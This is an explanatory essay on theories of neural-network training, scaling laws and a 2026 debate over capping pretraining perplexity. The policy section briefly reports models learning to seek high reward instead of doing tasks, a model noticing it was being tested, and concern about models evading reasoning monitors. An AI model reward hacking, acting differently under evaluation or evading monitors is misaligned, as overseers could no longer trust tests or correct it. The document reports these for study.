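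Suppose that such a network has to learn this task (the numbers are invented):

- y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
- y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Adding the two lines gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The task therefore has two independent components, a sum with strength 3 and a difference with strength 1. Saxe and colleagues split larger tasks in the same way using the singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra. We write s for the strength of a component in the data and u for the strength the network has learned so far.

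For each component, let a be the strength of the weights leading into the hidden layer and b the strength of the weights leading out, so that u = ab. With small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-u), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-u)$$

where t counts passes through the training data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The product rule then gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2u, and the equation becomes

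$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

This is the equation for the product p in the two-weight network, with s in place of 4, so the learning curve has the same shape, with a plateau at the start. If u starts at u₀, the time it takes to reach half of s is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

| Strength s | Starting value u₀ | Time to learn half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.33τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ |
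| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90τ |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91τ |

The network learns the sum well before the difference. At 1.33τ, when it has learned half of the sum, it has learned only about 1 per cent of the difference.

We can also use the formula to work out what a change to the data would do. Suppose we change the task to y₁ = 2.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and y₂ = 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. The sum still has strength 3, but the strength of the difference rises from 1 to 2. The network now learns half of the difference in 1.90τ instead of 3.45τ and learns the sum exactly as before, so the change meets the separability condition.

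The last row of the table shows the effect of the starting scale. Making u₀ a thousand times smaller only doubles the time.

None of these levers refers to a particular neuron. The strength s is a property of the data, so it is the same for every random seed. Reordering or rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change u. A rule such as "strengthen this component and the network will learn it sooner" therefore still holds when the network is retrained.

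### Where the linear solution breaks down

The derivation leaves out the nonlinearity. It also assumes that a and b start equal, that the starting weights line up with the components of the task, and that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The first of these assumptions matters a great deal. If a starts at 1 and b at 0.001, u₀ is still 0.001, but the network learns half of a component of strength 1 in about 0.60τ instead of 3.45τ. Anyone who wants to intervene by changing the starting scale therefore has to specify how it is divided between the layers. In linear networks, a large enough learning rate can bring the layers into balance during training. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in a nonlinear network that classified photographs, the balance was strongest at a learning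 rate of 0.01 and weaker at higher and lower rates.

If the inputs are correlated, the components can interact, so a change meant for one may also affect when the network learns another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for this case that predict simulation results well, but presents them as a conjecture.

Saxe and colleagues tested the other assumptions by simulation, using an artificial dataset of 32 items with 1,000 features each. Their formula came reasonably close to the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights, and to the curves of networks with a nonlinear function called tanh. They warn that the tanh result probably depends on the problem. A tanh network is almost linear while its weights are small, so they expect the formulas to become inaccurate as the weights grow.

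They also used the theory to choose an intervention. According to their equations, very deep linear networks need not take many more steps to train than shallow ones, provided that each component starts out fairly strong and passes through the layers without mixing with the others. Starting each layer with a random *orthogonal* matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it, nearly meets these conditions. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, training time grew with depth for linear networks with ordinary random initial weights but not for those with orthogonal ones. The difference was modest at about six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time.

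### Infinitely wide networks

Linear networks are linear in their inputs. Another simplification keeps the nonlinear steps but makes the network linear in its *weights*. It relies on the weights changing only slightly, in which case the output changes by approximately the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that weight.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used this to describe how training on one input x changes the output for another input x′. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) multiplies each weight's slope at x by its slope at x′ and adds up the results. In the two-weight network with weights of 2 and 3, the slopes for a positive input x are 3x and 2x, so

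$$K(x,x') = 9xx' + 4xx' = 13xx'$$

With the same training example as before (input 1, correct output 4, learning rate 0.01), the output is 2 too high, so one update changes the output for an input x′ by −0.01 × 13 × 2 × x′. For an input of 1, this gives the same 5.74 we found earlier. For an input of 2, which isn't in the training data, the output falls from 12 to 11.48. The kernel can therefore be used to predict how training on some examples generalises to others.

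In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, given suitably scaled starting weights. It then depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variance of its starting weights.

The kernel stays constant because the change in output is spread across many neurons. Suppose n neurons feed the output, each through a factor of 1/√n. If each neuron changes by 1/√n in the helpful direction, it adds 1/n to the output, and all n together add 1. With 10,000 neurons, each has to change by only about 0.01, and with a million, by 0.001. The network can therefore learn the task while its *features*, the hidden activations for a given input, stay almost exactly as they were at the random start.

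With a constant kernel and a squared-error loss, the error splits into components that shrink exponentially, each at its own rate λ. A component halves in time ln 2/λ, which is 0.23 for a rate of 3 and 0.69 for a rate of 1. The error never plateaus, and its initial size doesn't affect these times. Jacot and colleagues see the difference in rates as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slowest components.

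Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict the test error of such linearised networks from the kernel and the structure of the data. Someone planning to change the depth or the nonlinear function can therefore calculate the new kernel and estimate the effect. But the estimates are often too pessimistic for ordinary networks, which learn useful features and so need fewer examples. The theory also can't guide anyone who wants a network to learn different features, because networks in this limit don't learn any. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, so the theory may describe fine-tuning better.

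### Lazy and rich learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying a network's output by a large number α is enough to make the network behave like this, even if it isn't enormously wide.

Suppose the two-weight network now starts with both weights at 1, and its output for an input of 1 is α(w₁w₂ − 1), which is initially zero. The correct output is still 4. If α is 1, the product of the weights has to reach 5, so each weight grows from 1 to 2.24. If α is 100, the product only has to reach 1.04, so each weight grows to 1.02. Apart from the constant factor α², the kernel at an input of 1 is w₁² + w₂². It rises from 2 to 10 when α is 1, but only from 2 to 2.08 when α is 100, so the network with the larger α is almost linear in its weights throughout training.

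Chizat and colleagues call this *lazy training*. Researchers call learning *rich* when weights and features change substantially. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, the movement of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/α and the network's outputs approach those of its linearised version. The theorem covers almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero.

They then tested the effect of α on VGG-11, a standard image network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network with values of α from 1 to 10 million, keeping the architecture, data and learning rate the same. They also divided the loss by α², because a larger output would otherwise have made the training steps larger in effect, giving α a second way to influence the result. To check for laziness, they measured how many hidden neurons responded to the same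 inputs after training as before. The network gradually became lazy as α grew, while its accuracy fell considerably and then levelled off.

A second experiment used wider networks and compared an α of 1 with an α of 10 million. Test accuracy was 89.7 per cent for the ordinary VGG-11 and 61.7 per cent for the lazy one. For ResNet, another image network, it was 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. Older methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features reach 82 to 84 per cent, so the lazy networks did badly even for models that don't learn features. They also got only 55 to 61 per cent right on their training data, which suggests that much of the gap came from difficulty fitting the data.

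The theorem correctly identified a setting, a single number in the code, that moves a network between two kinds of learning. It didn't predict the loss of accuracy. Chizat and colleagues say it wasn't clear in advance whether lazy training would be desirable, so they had to measure its effect.

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, tested the same intervention on a wider range of networks, including vision transformers. They divided each network's output by a number γ, which they varied from 0.00001 to 100,000. A small γ makes learning lazy and a large one makes it rich. Both regimes appeared in every type of network they tested.

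They also found that γ and the learning rate have to change together. From a linear model they derived that the best learning rate grows as γ² in the lazy regime and as γ^(2/L) in the very rich regime, where L is the number of layers. Raising γ from 100 to 10,000 in a four-layer network therefore requires a learning rate ten times as high. The measurements on nonlinear networks agreed with these rules. Someone who changed γ alone could easily blame γ for poor results caused by an unsuitable learning rate.

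Rich networks usually matched or beat those with a γ of 1 if they trained long enough on fresh data. In earlier experiments that reused a fixed dataset, however, strong feature learning made performance worse. The effect of γ on the kind of learning therefore seems more invariant than its effect on accuracy.

A related intervention is to change the scale of the starting weights. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the overall scale and the relative scale of different layers both influence where a network falls on a continuum between lazy and rich learning. It is harder to predict how the scale affects which particular solution a network finds. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies transformers that learn to sort lists in one of two ways, only one of which also works on lists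 longer than those in training.

Changing the scale of one layer relative to the other steered the transformers toward one algorithm or the other. When both layers had the same scale, very large starting weights nearly always led to the algorithm that fails on longer lists, while very small ones led to each algorithm about half the time. Some values in between favoured one algorithm and some the other. This result gives developers a reason to avoid very large starting weights, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are always better.

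### Solvable models with nonlinear steps

In most realistic networks the features change and the nonlinear steps matter, so neither kind of linearisation is enough. Simon and colleagues list many newer models that keep both properties, but each covers only part of the problem and nobody has yet unified them. Many also need special conditions. For instance, *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) proposes a single model for sudden learning and scaling laws, but its training equation can be solved only for special starting weights or data.

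Kunin and colleagues analysed two-layer networks whose starting weights are tiny. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. Each neuron slowly turns towards a pattern that would reduce the remaining error, and grows as it does so. When the first neuron becomes large enough, the loss drops suddenly. This changes the remaining error, and the other dormant neurons start to adjust to it.

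They applied this to modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 20-hour clock, for example, 15 + 8 = 3. Interpretability researchers had already found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, but hadn't explained why the waves appear or in what order. Kunin and colleagues encoded the numbers using three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formula for the loss adds the squared strengths of the waves that the network hasn't yet learned and divides by 20. The loss should therefore start at 6.56 and fall in steps to 1.56, 0.31 and 0.

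The simulated network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its training closely followed the theory. The way to intervene is again to change the data. The minimum wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes this wait eight times as long if the dormant neurons are the same size. However, the derivation requires neurons that square their input and assumes that all the neurons for one wave become active together.

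Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) took a less rigorous approach in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. They solved a substitute model that applies one nonlinear operation to the whole hidden layer, whereas an ordinary network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The resulting equation needs only a few variables and roughly predicts the loss curves of ordinary two-layer networks on simple tasks. It also predicts that, other things being equal, a network takes about 1.4 times as many steps to learn the product of two inputs as to learn the square of one, and this matched their experiments.

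Turnbull and colleagues call this success surprising, because no chain of approximations leads from the ordinary network to the substitute. The equation is therefore derived for the substitute, and the evidence that it applies to ordinary networks comes from measurements. The equation treats all neurons as interchangeable, and its predictions get worse on tasks where neurons specialise strongly.

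A model from July 2026 is more relevant to controlling language models. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in a network's activations. If "gender" is such a direction, the step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, used the model to derive how this alignment develops during training. They measured alignment by the cosine between the two steps, which is 1 when they are parallel.

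Their simplest model is a two-layer linear network that learns about shape and colour. The final alignment of the shape concept is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where ν measures how strongly the data depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone. This "noise" has one value for the inputs (ν_x) and another for the target outputs (ν_y). If both are 0.25, the final alignment is 0.6. Removing the noise from the targets raises it to 1, however noisy the inputs are.

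That last prediction fails for networks with ReLUs. In a nonlinear version of the model, with further symmetry assumptions, noise-free targets produce perfect alignment only if ν_x is at most 1. With extremely noisy inputs, the alignment approaches −1, so the two steps point in opposite directions. A developer who relied on the linear formula could remove the noise from the labels and still not get the alignment it predicts.

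Other predictions of the linear model held better in ResNets. Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on pictures of coloured shapes, with 20 random seeds. As the model predicts, smaller starting weights led to a higher peak in alignment, and deeper networks ended training with higher alignment.

They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two kinds of nonlinear function never strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it. To test this in large trained models, they replaced the nonlinear function in one block with a step that passed its input through unchanged, then measured the activations just after that block. In the image model DINOv3, alignment improved or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, it improved for all 18 concepts they tested, each a translation between two languages. Simple classifiers that read these concepts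 from the activations generalised better or equally well for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

These models are transformers with many layers, and the proof doesn't cover their nonlinear function, GELU. The theory still suggested which operation to remove and correctly predicted the direction of the effect, though not its size. The experiment improved how well researchers could read concepts from the activations but didn't test whether the resulting directions are better for changing what the model writes.

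## Laws fitted to many training runs

Nobody can solve the training equations of a large language model, but developers have to decide how big the next one should be before they pay to train it. They train many smaller models, measure the results and fit a curve. The curve's variables are usually ones a developer can set directly, such as the number of weights, so the obvious way to test the curve is to train the model it predicts will perform best.

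### Making a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 2.30 if p is 1/10. L is the average loss over a large body of text. *Perplexity* is e^L, so a loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

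Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and doubling N cuts it by about 21 per cent. The third is the penalty for too little text, and doubling D cuts it by about 18 per cent.

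Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model with more weights trains on fewer tokens. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The table compares Gopher with a smaller model trained on more text with about the same compute.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
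|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the third term, which shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Chinchilla has a quarter as many weights as Gopher, which adds only 0.03 to the predicted loss, while its extra training text reduces the loss by 0.09.

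### The Chinchilla test

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, using the fit to choose N and D. This tested the fit by intervention, and on a model with over four times as many weights as the largest they had fitted. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied documents. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0.

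Some of the gain may come from other differences between the models. Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a different mix of training documents and a newer version of the training rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found to work better. So the test supports the direction of the prediction more firmly than its size, but the direction was what DeepMind needed. Most of the largest models of the time had the same imbalance as Gopher.

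### An earlier law with different advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan (the physicist, not the philosopher of neuroscience), Sam McCandlish and colleagues fitted an earlier law, in which the best number of weights grows as the 0.73 power of the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) put the power at about 0.5. With a budget a hundred times larger, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times as big, trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by ten. OpenAI followed the 2020 analysis when it gave GPT-3 175 billion weights and only 300 billion tokens of training text.

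Both groups had fitted smooth curves to many careful measurements of similar networks. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the groups' results differed because of the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. The 2020 team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths, which puts the shorter runs at a disadvantage.

Two later studies found other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected three problems. The 2020 team had left the final layer out of its compute estimates, although that layer accounts for much of the computation in a small model. They had also used the same long warm-up (an initial period of low learning rates) for every model, so small models spent much of their short training at low learning rates.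 Small models also needed different optimizer settings from large ones. Correcting these problems removed the gap and brought the result close to the Hoffmann rule, even without matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the gap to how the 2020 team counted weights. The team excluded the embeddings, a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small transformer with 8 layers of width 512 has about 25 million weights in the embeddings and about as many in the rest of the network, so leaving out the embeddings halves the count. In a transformer the size of GPT-3, the embeddings are less than half a per cent of the total. The omission therefore distorts the slope at small sizes, and Pearce and Song got a power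 close to 0.73 when they simulated the Hoffmann law under the 2020 conditions.

The warm-up is the most instructive of these mistakes. Increasing model size N in the 2020 experiments also changed how well the training settings suited the model, so part of the apparent benefit of size came from better settings. This is a failure of separability, and more runs of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong exponent.

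### Fitting the constants again

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered about 240 of the original data points from a graph in the Hoffmann paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points badly, and their margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original fitting program had apparently stopped before it reached the best values.

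The lower half of the table follows from the constants in the upper half. The last row uses Gopher's computing budget, 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

| | Hoffmann constants | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
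| Best use of the budget | 32 billion weights, 3.0 trillion tokens | 72 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens |

Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but by less than half as much. By the original constants, Chinchilla should have been much smaller, with the 32 billion weights shown in the last row. Hoffmann and colleagues gave 40 billion, and the difference comes from rounding the exponents. Their two other analyses of the same runs gave 67 and 63 billion, and they chose a model near those sizes. The re-fitted formula agrees with that choice.

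The error did little harm because the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Even with the original constants, the predicted loss for 70 billion weights is only 0.006 higher than at the supposed optimum. Developers can therefore intervene successfully with constants that are noticeably wrong, as long as they stay near model sizes where the errors cancel out.

The constants also vary between laboratories. When Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it fitted a law to its own data and estimated that the best size was 402 billion weights, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per weight, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta built a model of almost exactly that size. Developers still use Hoffmann's method for deriving a law, but each has to estimate the constants again for its own data and methods.

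### Laws for mixing data

A developer also has to choose what kinds of text to train on. Jiasheng Ye and colleagues, in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), fitted a formula for the loss on each kind of text i:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

Here r_j is the share of the training data from source j, and t_ij measures how that source affects the loss on text of kind i. A negative t_ij means that the source lowers that loss.

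Suppose the only sources are computer code and web pages, and r is the share of code (the numbers are invented). Let the loss on code be 1 + 2e^(−3r) and the loss on web pages 2 + 0.5e^r. Raising the share of code from 10 to 30 per cent lowers the loss on code from 2.48 to 1.81 and raises the loss on web pages from 2.55 to 2.67. If the developer gives both losses equal weight, the best share of code is about 62 per cent. Because the shares must add up to one, adding code means removing web pages. A mixing law includes this side effect in its constants, whereas the Hoffmann formula has no term for it.

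Ye and colleagues fitted their law to small models and used ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate to larger ones. They then chose a training data mixture for a model with a billion weights. The model performed about as well as one trained for 48 per cent more steps on the standard mixture.

Qian Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *RegMix* (2024). They trained 512 models of a million weights each on different mixtures, fitted a regression to the results and used it to pick a mixture for a model a thousand times larger. Of 64 models of the larger size, each trained on a different mixture, the one trained on the chosen mixture performed best. Some of the fitted effects were counterintuitive. For example, general web text improved benchmark performance more than Wikipedia did, though most people would consider Wikipedia better written.

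Mayee Chen and colleagues compared several methods for choosing a data mixture in *Aioli* (2024), and none consistently beat taking an equal share from every source. The formulas could describe the losses well, but the methods estimated the constants inaccurately. Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in *AutoScale* (2024) that the best mixture changes with the amount of training data. Sources such as Wikipedia help most in short runs, while varied web text keeps helping in longer ones. A mixture chosen using small models may therefore be wrong for a large one, unless the law also describes how the best mixture changes.

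### Laws for reinforcement learning

After *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training rule makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), looked for a law of this stage in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. A success rate can't rise above 1, so they used a curve that levels off:

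$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{half}/C)^{k}}$$

R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_half is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to R_max, and k sets how steep the rise is. If R₀ is 0.2, R_max is 0.6, k is 1 and C_half is 10,000 hours, the success rate is 0.4 after 10,000 hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

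This separates changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model reach it sooner. A developer can't tell the two apart by comparing methods after a short run. When Khatri and colleagues made a small technical change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Several other popular choices mostly affected speed.

The researchers combined the best choices into one method and used it to train a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This extrapolation was much shorter than Chinchilla's, and the test problems were mathematical, like those in training. The law worked well for deciding which method deserved a large budget, but it doesn't predict how the same training affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

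### What an average leaves out

The scaling law for loss also doesn't show where a model improves, because a fall of 0.05 in average loss could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from large gains on a few subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 passages from each of their two models for toxic language. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, so Chinchilla was no less toxic even though it predicted text better. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin and colleagues found that the larger models of the time were often less truthful on questions about popular misconceptions, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

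Even when a skill improves as the loss falls, it may not improve at the same pace. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and each has the same independent chance of being right. Raising that chance from 80 to 95 per cent raises the model's success rate on the whole task from 11 to 60 per cent. A smooth change in average loss can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly.

Developers can sometimes fit a second curve that predicts a particular test score from loss. Meta did this for a set of school science questions, extrapolating over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, and slightly underestimated the final Llama 3 model's score. But the method requires an existing test on which existing models do well enough to supply the data, so it is little help with a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

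A theory of the exponents would help developers anticipate when a law will change. In solvable models, theorists can derive a scaling law from how quickly the strengths of the data's components fall off. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws for realistic networks among ten open problems. In 2026, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues used statistics of the text itself to calculate the exponent for the amount of data, and their results matched small language models trained on two datasets. No theory yet predicts the exponents across architectures, training methods and the mixed data that large developers use, so after any substantial change these developers have to train a new set of models and fit the curve again.

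### A proposed limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss to hold back AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity. In the central passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree not to go below some level of loss until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

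OpenAI's models are already close to that range. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, both measured on OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to preserve human control. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

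There is a good case for the measure. It is a single number that reflects a wide range of abilities, it doesn't saturate as many benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning. It also takes account of better algorithms. Laws in California and New York identify the most powerful models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time.

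Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an "excellent research tool". He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

The first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and the Chinese report both give Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

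| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining barely improved over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

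### What developers would do under a limit

Like the Phillips curve, the relation between loss and capability comes from a period when nobody was trying to exploit it. A limit would give developers a reason to change the things that kept the relation stable, which is the problem Lucas described.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. But developers could also improve pretraining when these figures were produced. Under a limit, they would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, and the 52 per cent would probably rise. Ivanov also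 doubts that the estimate would hold under a limit.

Developers could also change the loss per token without changing the model's abilities, most simply through the tokenizer. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. The loss per token is 1.54 for the first and 1.18 for the second, although they predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, on a shared set of texts, would remove this problem.

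Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice this, but Kaplan lists subtler methods, according to 凤凰网, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. These can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, just as moving the needle on Woodward's barometer doesn't change the weather. Developers would lose almost nothing by using them, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

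Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit might make AI less safe by encouraging smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in one task's rewards can teach a model to seek a high score rather than do the task as intended. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent Claude models did better the larger they were, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the models differ in more than pretraining and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges OpenAI's opposite concern, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

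Pachocki had anticipated part of this. The proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki lists the neglect of later training among four difficulties. They see another difficulty, since laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms during a pause and could catch up quickly once it ended. They still favour a limit because they think a temporary slowdown is worthwhile and the rules could improve with experience. I think Kaplan's figures rule out using perplexity alone, but they don't count against a limit that also covers reinforcement learning.

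Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the results. The index is harder to fake, since a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about it. But nobody can measure it until reinforcement learning has made the model capable, whereas loss is available before that training begins.

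## Experiments that used theory to change training

Developers can use a scaling law to choose a model's size, but they also have to choose a learning rate, and they can't afford to train a full-size model several times to find the best rate. They could fit another curve for the best learning rate at each size. Or they could use the training equations to derive how the learning rate should change as a network grows, and train the large network at the derived rate. Because they derive the change before anyone has tried it, the training run directly tests whether the equations can be used to control training.

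### Keeping updates the same size at every width

Put n copies of the two-weight network side by side, leave out the ReLU and add up their outputs. For an input of 1, the output is

$$y = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n$$

where the u's are the input layer and the v's the output layer. In standard practice, the u's start at random values with a typical size of 1, and the v's with a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so the output starts at a similar size whatever the width n.

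The first update upsets this balance. Gradient descent adds to each v an amount proportional to its u, and to each u an amount proportional to its v. If the output is too low and the proportion is 0.1 at a learning rate of 1, the new v's raise the output by 0.1 × (u₁² + … + uₙ²). Squares can't cancel, so the rise is about 0.1n, or 1,000 in a network of width 10,000.

The table shows how much each layer's update changes the output under three rules, ignoring a small random term.

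| Rule | Width | Change from the output layer | Change from the input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 1 for both layers | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate of 1/n for both layers | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Maximal update parameterization | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Lowering the learning rate to 1/n prevents the explosion, but the input layer of a wide network then hardly learns. *Maximal update parameterization*, or μP, solves both problems by starting the v's at a typical size of 1/n and using a learning rate of 1/n for the output layer and n for the input layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP by asking which rules would let an infinitely wide network keep learning features.

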